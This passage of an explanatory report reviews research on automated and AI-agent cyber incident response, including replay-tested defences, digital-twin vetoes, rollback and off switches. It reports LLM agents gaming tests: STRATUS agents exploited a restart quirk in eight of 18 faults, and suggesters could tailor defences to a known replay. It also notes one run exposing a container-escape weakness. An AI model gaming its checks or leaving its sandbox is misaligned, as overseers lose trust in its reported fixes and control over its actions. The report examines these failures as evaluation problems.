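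| Version | Attempts | Kept connectivity | Succeeded | Cost per success | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 600 | 92.0% | 10.7% | $0.84 | 9.3 min |
| Separate agents, no revision | 599 | 94.3% | 38.6% | $0.57 | 4.1 min |
| Full system | 583 | 88.0% | 46.7% | $1.01 | 4.4 min |

Dividing the work among agents accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, and the critic's feedback accounts for the rest. With that feedback, however, the agents proposed more aggressive defences, which broke connectivity more often, and each success cost nearly twice as much as without revision. Since the replay rejects the failures, a low success rate mostly wastes time and money. Even the single agent, allowed up to ten attempts per run, found at least one successful defence in 78% of its runs, compared with 98% for the full system.

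The defences that failed are the strongest argument for replaying attacks. The full system made 139 attempts to filter traffic at firewalls and other network devices, and only 5.8% succeeded. Many of the rules followed good practice and were worded correctly, but they were on a device that the attack traffic didn't pass through, or came after another rule that had already allowed the traffic. The critic could not detect these mistakes by reading the commands, and they appeared only when the attack ran.

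Changes to individual computers did much better. Tightening permissions and login settings succeeded in 63.3% of 341 attempts, and restricting which programs an account could run succeeded in 82.1% of 39. Together they produced about nine in ten of the full system's successes. They might also be the easiest changes for a different attacker to avoid. Some attempts failed even against the scripted attack because they disabled one program but the attacker's tools could use an equivalent.

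### What counts as success

The 46.7% figure counts every defence that reduced the number of successful attack steps, whether or not it saved the victim's files. In the ransom attack, a defence that only stopped the attacker from leaving a note would count, although the files would still be encrypted. In the data-smuggling attack, a defence that only stopped the attacker from deleting temporary files afterwards would also count. Frydman and colleagues scored each step because this shows the agents where a defence takes effect. A company choosing a response would also want to know whether the attacker achieved the main goal.

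The agents may also tailor the defence to the test, because the suggester reads the record of the same attack that the judge later replays. To limit this, the instructions forbid defences that only block known addresses or only monitor the attack. The researchers also routed the attacker's control channel outside the defended network, so the agents couldn't pass the test by cutting it. A stricter test would score the defence against a variant of the attack that the suggester had not seen.

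Frydman and colleagues also tested defences in combination. They added each successful defence to a second copy of the network and kept it if the attack did no better than before and the network kept its connectivity. With the full system, the share of successful attack steps had fallen by about 52 percentage points by the fourth defence, where the improvement levelled off. With the single agent, the improvement levelled off at about 28 points.

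The 52-point figure may understate the result. In the published list of steps, every attack ends with the two connectivity checks, which a good defence should allow. If the score includes these checks, and every step succeeds before any defence is added, the largest possible reduction without breaking connectivity is between 67 and 75 points, depending on the attack. The stacking method may also have missed better combinations, because it never removed a defence after adding it.

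Engineers review the defences that pass and decide whether to deploy them. The system itself does not change live networks. The researchers have not compared the agents with human experts, so it is unknown whether an engineer would have found better defences in the same time. One run exposed a known weakness that lets a program escape from its container, the isolated environment it runs in. A replica that runs attacks therefore needs to be well separated from the real network.

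### What a ping and a web request miss

COHORT checks legitimate services from the computer that the attacker controls. That computer must get a reply when it sends a short message, called a ping, to a target on the internal network, and it must also be able to retrieve a web page from the internet.

Some of the defences could pass these checks and still stop a business from operating. One of them turns off password logins over SSH, a common method of logging in to another computer, and accepts only cryptographic keys. This would keep out an attacker with a stolen password. But if the file-server company's backup and order programs logged in over SSH with that same password, they would stop working too. The ping and the web request would still succeed, so the defence would pass even though it had halted orders. Frydman and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not cover delays or failures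 inside applications.

The checks can also reject a good response. At 02:14, the company's software should first isolate the sales computer, but an isolated computer cannot ping its neighbours or load a web page, so it would fail the checks. COHORT's test therefore suits lasting changes to a network better than containment. To test containment, the company needs a list of services that must keep running and a separate list of those it is willing to lose.

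### A veto for a water-treatment plant

Connectivity is an even weaker measure of health in an industrial plant, where a valve may end up in the wrong position if a command arrives half a second late. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the predicted effect on the plant before letting software change the network.

The system prevents attacks rather than responding to them. Every few minutes it changes the network addresses at which the plant's controllers appear, so an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. In tests, 14.8% of an intruder's probes reached a live address, compared with 99.5% when the addresses stayed fixed. An intruder who already knows a controller's real address can still send it commands. The system is nonetheless relevant to incident response, because software could check a containment action in much the same way.

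The digital twin is a neural network that learned the normal behaviour of SWaT, a water-treatment plant for security research, from five days of recordings. Before each address change, it forecasts tank levels and acidity over the next ten seconds. The safe range for one acidity reading, for example, is pH 6.75 to 7.25.

The veto keeps the forecast well inside that range. If *c* is the centre of the range, *h* is half its width and *x̂* is the forecast, the software allows the change only when

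|*x̂* − *c*| ≤ (1 − 0.20 − 0.076)*h* ≈ 0.72*h*.

The 0.20 is a margin for any disturbance that the address change causes. The 0.076 allows for the twin's forecasting error, which was below 0.076 99% of the time on recordings held back from training. For acidity, *c* is 7.0 and *h* is 0.25, so the forecast must lie between about 6.82 and 7.18. The software also rejects any physically impossible forecast, such as a tank filling faster than its pump allows, and any change that would take more than 50 milliseconds to install.

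About a tenth of the proposed address changes are vetoed, and the addresses then stay as they are until the next opportunity. This does little harm, because the intruder's map of them stays accurate for only a few minutes longer. But if the file-server company's software vetoed a containment action during an attack, it would need a smaller action ready to use instead.

### Time and equipment

The plant's controllers read their inputs and update their outputs every 500 milliseconds. The researchers allow a tenth of that time, 50 milliseconds, to decide on a change and install it. On a workstation, the whole process took 21.9 milliseconds on average. It would take 37.1 milliseconds if every stage reached its 99th-percentile time in the same run.

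A forecast is so much faster than a replay because the software runs no attack and tries no commands. But it covers only the quantities that the twin was trained to predict. For example, a forecast of tank levels would not show that the new addresses had cut off the plant's billing system.

The recordings came from the real plant, but the experiment used a simulated plant and an emulated network on ordinary computers, with no industrial equipment. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues timed the neural network on a workstation and on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 5 and an Nvidia Jetson, but timed the full process, including installing the change, only on the workstation. For the small computers' main processors, they estimated from measurements of smaller and larger batches that the three forecasts for one decision would take 17.7 and 27.4 milliseconds.

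These times may not hold on real switches. The researchers cite measurements of six commercial switch models, one of which could take up to 400 milliseconds to apply a change it had already confirmed. They plan to test with real controllers and switches, and expect preliminary results in early 2027.

### Fifty runs without a violation

The system recorded no safety violations in 50 simulated runs of half an hour each. A violation meant that a tank level or the acidity was outside its range in two consecutive one-second readings. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation in a run is 5.8%. That is a weak guarantee for a plant that runs continuously, because it is compatible with violations in an average of nearly three of the 48 half-hours in a day.

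The most similar competing method, which chooses address changes in a similar way but has no twin, had five violations. The difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.056). Two other methods had one violation each, but 50 runs are too few to distinguish one violation from none.

A better comparison is the same system without its veto, which recorded eight violations. If these occurred in eight different runs, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. So the veto probably prevents violations in the simulation.

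The veto may not need a neural network. An address change disturbs the computer network for tens of milliseconds, while the tanks take minutes to respond. A simple rule that allows changes only when current readings are near the middle of their ranges might work as well as a ten-second forecast. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested such a rule.

### When the twin itself is wrong

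An attacker who can corrupt the twin can make a dangerous action look safe. In BALLAST's threat model, the attacker can falsify up to 10% of the records used to retrain the neural network but can't alter the control software or the stored model directly.

The main protection is a check, made without the neural network, that the change in a tank's volume equals the water flowing in minus the water flowing out. At the plant's normal rates of 2.5 cubic metres an hour in and 1.8 out, the tank should gain 0.7 an hour. Suppose an attacker makes the sensor report a constant level, and the twin has learned from similar false readings to predict one. The twin's prediction matches the sensor's reading, but the water balance is off by 0.7 cubic metres an hour. This exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.35, so the software leaves the addresses unchanged and alerts an operator.

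The software also raises the alarm when the water balance is correct but the twin's forecast suddenly diverges from the sensor readings, because the twin is then the likely source of the error. A gradual divergence probably means that pumps and valves have worn and the twin needs retraining. An outdated twin can be as dangerous as a corrupted one. When the researchers gave the twin wrong settings to imitate several kinds of wear at once, violations rose from none to five.

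With these checks, the share of attacks in which a corrupted twin approved a dangerous change fell from 78.5% to 12.1%. It is unclear where the decimals come from, because the paper describes 100 yes-or-no trials, which could produce only whole percentages. The checks do not cover an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings and command records together so that the water balance still adds up.

The file-server company can't use a conservation law to check its replica of the office network, but it can compare the replica with independent records. Suppose an attacker removes the link between order processing and the backup account from the replica. A replay would then wrongly show that disabling the account is harmless. The identity system's login records would expose the error, because they show the order server using the account throughout the day. The comparison is useful only if the attacker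 can't also alter the login records.

### Commercial tools that retest a fix

Companies can already buy a form of the paired test. IBM's *What is breach and attack simulation?* describes fully automated tools that imitate real attackers' techniques to find weaknesses in an organisation's defences. Several products repeat the attack after somebody fixes the weakness.

Cymulate automates more of the work than most. Its Auto Mitigation product, which the company described in June 2026, writes a detection rule for the customer's endpoint software when a simulated attack gets through. It then sends the rule to the live endpoint software and repeats the attack. It can also make the customer's security tools block the files and addresses involved.

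This order differs from COHORT's, in which a defence passes its test before an engineer considers it for the live network. Cymulate's customers can reduce the risk by first running a rule in detection mode, which reports activity without blocking it. This helps to find false positives if someone reads the reports. Customers can also remove a rule, and some blocks can expire automatically. But the company's six-step workflow does not test whether business services still work.

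Other products leave the fix to people. The Hacker News' *From Detection to Resolution* (2025) introduces Pentera Resolve, which turns confirmed weaknesses into tasks for the teams responsible. Pentera says the product starts a new test after a fix and produces evidence for auditors. Strike's *How automated retesting is changing the way we fix vulnerabilities* describes recording each action that a human tester or Strike's own platform used to exploit a flaw, then replaying those actions after the fix. The second attack therefore closely matches the first, but again this doesn't test whether the fix stops an attacker who tries something else.

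Picus Security's *Automated Security Validation* also includes a retest and promises that every simulated attack is non-destructive. That promise doesn't cover the fix. A harmless simulation can confirm that a firewall rule blocks an attacker even if the rule also blocks customers.

The possible retest results have the same gap. CodeWall reports a completed retest as "remediated", "still vulnerable" or "inconclusive", and uses "inconclusive" when, for example, it can't reach the target. This is better than calling an unreachable server secure, but if the fix itself took the server down, the customer couldn't learn that from any of the three results.

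### A fuller test for the file server

The file-server company could test its plan to restrict the backup account with four checks:

| Check | What the company runs on the replica | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack progress | The recorded attack, then a version with alternative routes | No test file changes |
| Service health | Saves an invoice, makes a backup and restores a file from it | Each task works as it did before the change |
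| Side effects | Compares error logs, failed logins, speeds and log collection | No unexplained difference |
| Combined defences | Repeats the other checks with every planned change in place | The earlier results still hold |

To measure attack progress, the company should count damaged files as well as successful steps, because an attacker who is blocked at three steps out of four may still encrypt the contracts. In the version with alternative routes, the attacker could try the stolen password from another office computer or use a different encryption program.

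An attack may stop the order program by itself, so if an order fails after the replay, the company can't tell whether the attack or the defence caused the failure. The company should therefore run the service checks without an attack, once on the unchanged replica and once with the defence. The difference between the two results is the harm that the defence does when there is no attack, which is *F* in the rule for deciding what may run without approval. Measuring the outage on the replica gives a better basis for *F* than guessing, although someone still has to estimate what the outage would cost.

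A defence may pass every check in a test at noon and then stop the nightly backup at 01:00, because the backup wasn't running during the test. To catch this, the company has to start the backup by hand during the test or move the replica's clock forward. It should do the same for month-end accounts and other rare jobs.

The comparison of side effects is meant to find changes that the service checks were not designed to detect. For example, a firewall rule might stop the sales office's computers from sending their logs to the monitoring system. Staff could still work, and the number of alerts would fall, but only because the company could no longer see what was happening on those computers.

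Defensive changes that each pass a test alone can still break a service when combined. Suppose sales staff can open files directly or through a web portal. Closing either route passes the service check because the other still works, but closing both cuts staff off from their files. Ten planned changes contain 45 pairs, which may be too many to replay individually. The company can test the complete set first, then remove one change at a time if something breaks. It should also drop changes that add no protection, because each one might break a service that nobody thought to check. COHORT keeps such changes as an extra layer of defence.

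## What if a response that passed its test fails in the live network?

Suppose the file-server company's plan has passed its tests on the replica. The plan gives the backup and order programs separate accounts, then disables the old account they shared. But three weeks ago the finance team added a payroll job to the live order-processing server, which nobody has copied to the replica since. At 04:00 each night the job uses the old account to read timesheets from the file server, then sends the bank a payment file for temporary staff. The plan stops this job, but the tests couldn't reveal that because the replica doesn't contain the job.

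### Why a result may not carry over

The payroll job is a dependency missing from the replica because the copy is out of date. Tests on even a perfect copy of every machine could give the wrong result if nobody works on it, since people restart computers, retry failed logins and open files by routes that no test includes. Timing can also differ. The order program might switch to its new password within a second on an idle replica but keep trying the old password for ten minutes on the busy live server.

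The live attack may also differ from the replayed one. The software may have missed a second stolen account, or the attacker may respond to losing one account by deleting files.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, collected the views of 25 specialists on why defence agents trained in simulation may perform poorly on real networks. They distinguish two causes. The simulated machines, users and attackers may be unrealistic, or the designers may have set the agent's task badly, for example by rewarding the wrong thing or by making the agent take turns with an attacker when events on a real network overlap. They warn that an agent can learn to exploit a quirk that exists only in the simulator. They consider realistic users as important as realistic attackers, because without simulated users an agent may learn to stop attacks in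 ways that also stop normal work.

A small simplification in a simulation can hide a step of the repair. *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (Cheah, Stone and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated attack that diverts a military convoy by sending false positions to the lead vehicle's navigation module. With a simple model of the module, blocking the false messages was enough, because the next correct reading put the vehicle back on course. A more realistic module ignores readings that are far from its current estimate. Once the attack has shifted that estimate, the module rejects the correct readings, so the defender also has to reset it. Blocking the messages alone would pass a test on the simple model but leave a convoy with the more realistic module off course.

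### Early experiments

In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (2023), Nyberg and Johnson examined how well learned responses work despite detector errors and against unfamiliar attackers. They tested the responses only in simulation. The defender saw alerts, some of them false, and could switch on defences that each carried a penalty while active. The researchers compared agents trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed "tripwire" rule, which switches on a defence as soon as an alert indicates an attack step that the defence would block.

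Across 15 combinations of false alarms and missed attacks, the learned agents scored −50 on average, the tripwire −73 and random choices −72, where zero is perfect. The learned agents were clearly better than the tripwire in all but two combinations. In those two, the detector missed no attacks but raised very many false alarms, and the difference could have been due to chance.

The results against unfamiliar attackers were less encouraging. An agent trained against an attacker that explores every nearby machine before going deeper did best against that attacker, but significantly worse against the others. Another agent was trained against an attacker that follows one path to its end before trying the next. It had the worst score against its own training opponent, but did much better on average against the rest. A good result against the attack used in training may therefore be a poor guide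 to how an agent will handle the next attack.

The learned agents also did worse than the tripwire once the simulated network had more than 20 possible attack steps. Nyberg and Johnson point out that their design gave the agent no way to undo a defence. Because the agent occasionally took an unlikely action, it could eventually switch on every defence even if the attacker did nothing.

Two other studies moved agents from a simulation to an emulated network. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, generated their simulator automatically and reported that the trained agent transferred fully. *NASimEmu* (2023) describes an attacking agent that performed credibly on ten emulated machines, although unreliable connections made some of its actions fail. Both agents succeeded on replicas of networks rather than on live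 ones.

### QinetiQ's evaluation

In April 2025, QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, described its evaluation of defence agents that three other companies had trained for the ARCD programme. QinetiQ first tested the agents in a simulator called PrimAITE, then moved the best one to a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE. Both environments represented a military communication network with two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives.

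QinetiQ measured whether the mission succeeded, which is more useful than counting compromised machines. It compared the network in its normal state, under attack, and under attack with the agent defending it. It also ran the agent without an attack to measure any harm the agent itself caused.

The move revealed differences in how the two environments were configured, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make agents more robust. Its account includes no scores, so it is evidence of the gap but not of its size.

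### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) describe a later test in Sweden in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained agents in a simulator and then let them defend an emulated network of 37 machines, which belonged to an invented organisation that buys spare parts and stores salary data. Every 30 seconds the software checked for new alerts, and the agent could respond by shutting down one machine, cutting one machine off from other parts of the network, or waiting.

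An automated attack tool had two hours. In its "guided" setting it kept to the fastest path to the payroll server, and in its "exploratory" setting it roamed more widely. Some runs included simulated staff who sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines. The researchers added up the cost of compromised machines and the cost of machines that the defender had made unavailable, counting both for as long as they lasted. Lower costs are better:

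| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned agent | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned agent, trained with alert errors | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | Not tested | 2,956 | Not tested | 2,875 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing had a lower cost than using any of the automated defenders. Adding users to the network raised the best agent's cost by about 80% and roughly doubled the costs of the other two. With users, each type of attack step that the software watched for had a 3.3% chance of a false alert every 30 seconds, compared with 1.7% without them. The best agent had trained with an error rate of 1% and the other learned agent with none. In the guided runs with users, training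 with that 1% error rate cut the cost by more than half.

The ranking depends on how the researchers weighed outages against intrusions. In the guided runs without users, the best agent would have beaten doing nothing if intrusions had counted for about 1.25 times as much. With users, intrusions would have had to count for about 3.4 times as much.

Against the exploratory attacker, the best agent did better than doing nothing, but its results varied widely. Each agent had about 30 runs, seven or eight for each column of the table, so the best agent's advantage in the runs with users could be chance. Only five people took part, and two of them faced the exploratory attacker. Those two people's costs were about a third of the best agent's, mainly because they were better at ignoring false alerts.

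The table compares defenders on the emulated network and doesn't measure how much worse each agent did there than in the simulator. The network also differed from the simulator by accident, because the machine where the attacks began was missing its monitoring software. As a result, the defenders couldn't see or shut down the attacker's base, while in the simulator a defender could lock the attacker out completely.

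Nyberg and colleagues also describe several failures that happened while they were setting up and running the experiments:

- They had planned to let agents remove user accounts, but the attack tool mostly took over the main administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine.
- Some commands never ran, for example because a queue was full, but the software recorded them as successful.
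- The first version of the blocking action also stopped the machine from sending alerts, so the agent could no longer see what was happening there.
- Simulated users switched machines back on after the agent had shut them down. The researchers eventually removed this ability.
- For several rounds the attack tool barely worked, and the researchers credited the defenders. They noticed only when they compared the agents with doing nothing.

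The file-server company could run into most of these problems. After each command, it should check the result on the target itself. If a machine suddenly goes silent, the company should treat that as a fault rather than as evidence that the attack has stopped.

### Checking the replica against the live network

A company can check a replica against the live network before relying on it. *A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense* (Baiardi and Sammartino, 2025) proposes doing this continuously. Its "security twin" is a model of a network's machines, connections and weaknesses. Software watches the live network for events that contradict the model. For instance, if one machine sends a message to another, the model should contain a connection between them. The researchers also scan live machines for weaknesses and compare the results with the model's list.

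This would catch many missing machines, but probably not the payroll job. The order server already connects to the file server all day with the same account, so a connection at 04:00 would not reveal the job. Baiardi and Sammartino also propose comparing individual machines in more detail, including their software settings. Comparing the scheduled jobs on the live order server with those on its copy would find the payroll job.

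Baiardi and Sammartino then simulate thousands of attacks on the twin, and argue that running more simulations makes them less likely to miss a possible attack. If the runs are independent, 3,000 of them leave only a 5% chance of missing an attack path that turns up once in 1,000 runs on average. But if the twin lacks a connection that the path needs, more simulations won't reveal it. They acknowledge blind spots such as systems that staff have installed without telling the IT department. They report no measurement of how closely a twin matched a real network.

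### Carrying out the plan in stages

Since some differences will remain, the company can carry out the tested plan a little at a time and watch the live services after each change. At 02:16 its software isolated the sales computer and restricted the old account to the two computers that normally use it. Suppose the tests finish and the analyst approves the rest of the plan at 03:40:

| Time | Change | What the software watches | When it stops | How it goes back |
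|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:40 | Moves the backup program to a new account | A small backup and a test restore | Either fails | Returns the program to the old account |
| 03:45 | Moves the order program to its own new account | 200 test invoices | Six or more fail | Returns the program to the old account |
| 03:55 | Locks the old account for 30 minutes | Refused logins on the two permitted computers | A company program tries to use the old account | Unlocks the account but keeps the restriction |
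| After the next month-end | Deletes the old account | Refused logins, as before | Deletion can't be stopped halfway | None |

The first two changes work. At 04:00 the payroll job tries to log in with the locked account, and the software detects the failed login and unlocks the account a minute later. The analyst restarts the job, which sends its payment file well before the bank's 06:00 deadline. The company can then give the payroll job its own account and try the lock again. If there are no problems in the next 30 minutes, it renews the lock for a day, and then until after month-end accounting, in case another job uses the old account only once a month.

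The stop conditions need to distinguish a harmful change from normal failures. Suppose 1% of invoices normally fail to save at the first attempt. Six or more of 200 test invoices would then fail only about 1.6% of the time. If the change had raised the failure rate to 10%, six or more failures would be almost certain. The company uses test invoices because few real ones arrive at 03:45, and with only ten invoices, a 10% failure rate would produce no failures 35% of the time.

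An attacker who still has the old password could also try to trigger a stop by attempting to log in from another computer, hoping the software will treat the refusal as a sign of a broken program and unlock the account. When deciding whether to unlock the account, the software should ignore refused logins from anywhere but the two permitted computers, and it should keep logins restricted to those two after unlocking it. If the attacker may have reached one of the permitted computers, a person should decide whether to unlock the account.

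The company can try a change on a few machines before making it on many. Suppose it wants to install a new firewall rule on 200 office computers and starts with five chosen at random. If the rule breaks something on half of the 200, the chance of seeing the problem on at least one of the five is 97%. If it breaks something on only four of the 200, the chance is about 10%, and starting with 50 computers would raise it only to about 69%. It makes sense to choose machines from different departments, including any that run unusual programs, and to wait long enough for their users to notice a fault. The hourly cap in the company's policy then limits how quickly the change can reach the remaining machines.

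### Expiry dates and an off switch

An urgent action that skips the stages can at least be temporary. A block that expires automatically limits the damage from a mistake, even if nobody notices it. The firewall or computer that enforces the block should run the timer, because a bad block may cut that device off from the response software, as happened with the alerts in the Swedish test.

A block that expires too early lets the attacker back in. If the sales computer's isolation lasted four hours from 02:16, it would end at 06:16, before anyone had examined the machine. It would be safer to keep the computer isolated until 09:30, when staff are at work, and have the software prompt them for a decision at 09:00. An attacker may wait for a block to end, so the company should renew it unless somebody has found and dealt with the cause of the alert.

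The company also needs an off switch that doesn't depend on the response software or on anything the software can disable. Staff might withdraw the software's credentials using a separate administrator account, from a computer on a separate part of the network. Regular practice would reveal hidden dependencies like the one that delayed Cloudflare's repair. Switching the software off doesn't undo its earlier actions. Existing blocks stay in place until they expire, and nothing renews them. Whoever uses the switch during an attack therefore needs a list of the blocks and their end times.

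### Undoing a failed repair and trying again

The best evidence on automatic rollback concerns ordinary cloud faults, such as incorrect settings, rather than attacks. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. If the repair makes things worse, another agent undoes it and the system tries a different repair.

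The system treats each repair as a batch of at most 20 commands. It records the state beforehand, runs the batch and measures the severity of the fault before and after:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights *w* reflect how much each problem matters. If the severity is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, the system undoes the commands in reverse order. Only one agent at a time may change anything. The system refuses actions that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

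On 13 faults in a test environment, the researchers compared the full system with two simpler versions, all using the language model GPT-4o:

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

Retrying added little unless the system first undid the failed attempt. The difference was large for such a small set of faults, and it supports the idea that a bad repair can make the next one harder. In a second set of 18 faults, the system repaired half, but Chen and colleagues found that in eight of the 18 it had exploited a quirk of the test. The simulated faults disappeared when the affected component restarted, but a real faulty setting would remain after a restart.

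The guarantee that a repair never leaves the system worse off applies only once the batch has finished. In one of the researchers' examples, an upgrade first shuts down every copy of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 22 before it falls to 11. Customers would notice the shutdown, even though the other agents don't see the batch's intermediate states. The guarantee also assumes that undoing an action restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is difficult when a program has interacted with outside systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 review, recommends reversible actions for AI agents, but notes that the evidence for its recommended practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

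Using the same method against an attack would require several changes. An attacker also changes the network, which breaks the rule that only one agent may change it. Restoring the state from before the response could bring back the attacker's session or a stolen password. The severity formula could also lead to wrong decisions. A block that cuts off alerts would lower the score, so the software would keep the block. If a thief who is quietly copying contracts sets off a single alert, isolating the thief's computer clears the alert but makes one machine unavailable and breaks one service commitment. With equal weights, the severity rises from one to two, so the software reconnects the computer.

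The company should therefore check separately whether the attack is contained and whether its services work. If a service check fails, the system could undo the latest change, as with the old account, but leave the earlier containment in place until somebody confirms that it is no longer needed.

### What rollback can't restore

Switching a computer back on doesn't recover the evidence that was in its memory. The Swedish experiment allowed agents to shut machines down and lowered their score for the lost availability, but not for the lost evidence. Training on such a score doesn't reward an agent for copying the memory first. The file-server company can require a memory copy before any non-urgent shutdown.

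Rollback can't undo a missed deadline either. If the payroll job had failed until 07:00, unlocking the account would have fixed it, but the temporary staff would still have been paid late. Customers who couldn't place an order may already have bought elsewhere.

Repeating a transaction can cause further harm. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 workflows and 36 faults for testing whether AI agents recover correctly, covers the risk that an agent will charge an account twice because it lost contact with a system during the first payment and didn't know whether the payment had gone through. The analyst who restarts the payroll job faces the same risk if the connection failed after the bank received the file, and should ask the bank before resending it.

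Wiping an infected machine destroys evidence and any files that aren't backed up. Copying the entire disk first makes the wipe reversible, but a 500-gigabyte disk takes about 56 minutes to copy at 150 megabytes a second. An isolated machine can usually wait that long. If it can't, the company can put in a new disk and keep the old one.

Isolating the sales computer also reveals to the attacker that the company has noticed the attack, and reconnecting it can't undo that. An attacker with two more stolen accounts may start using them immediately or destroy whatever is within reach. This is a reason not to lock the stolen accounts one by one, because the attacker would have time to react after the first. The company can instead prepare in stages, by moving its own programs to new accounts and checking that they work, which the attacker is less likely to notice. It can then simultaneously lock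 all the accounts it believes the attacker holds.
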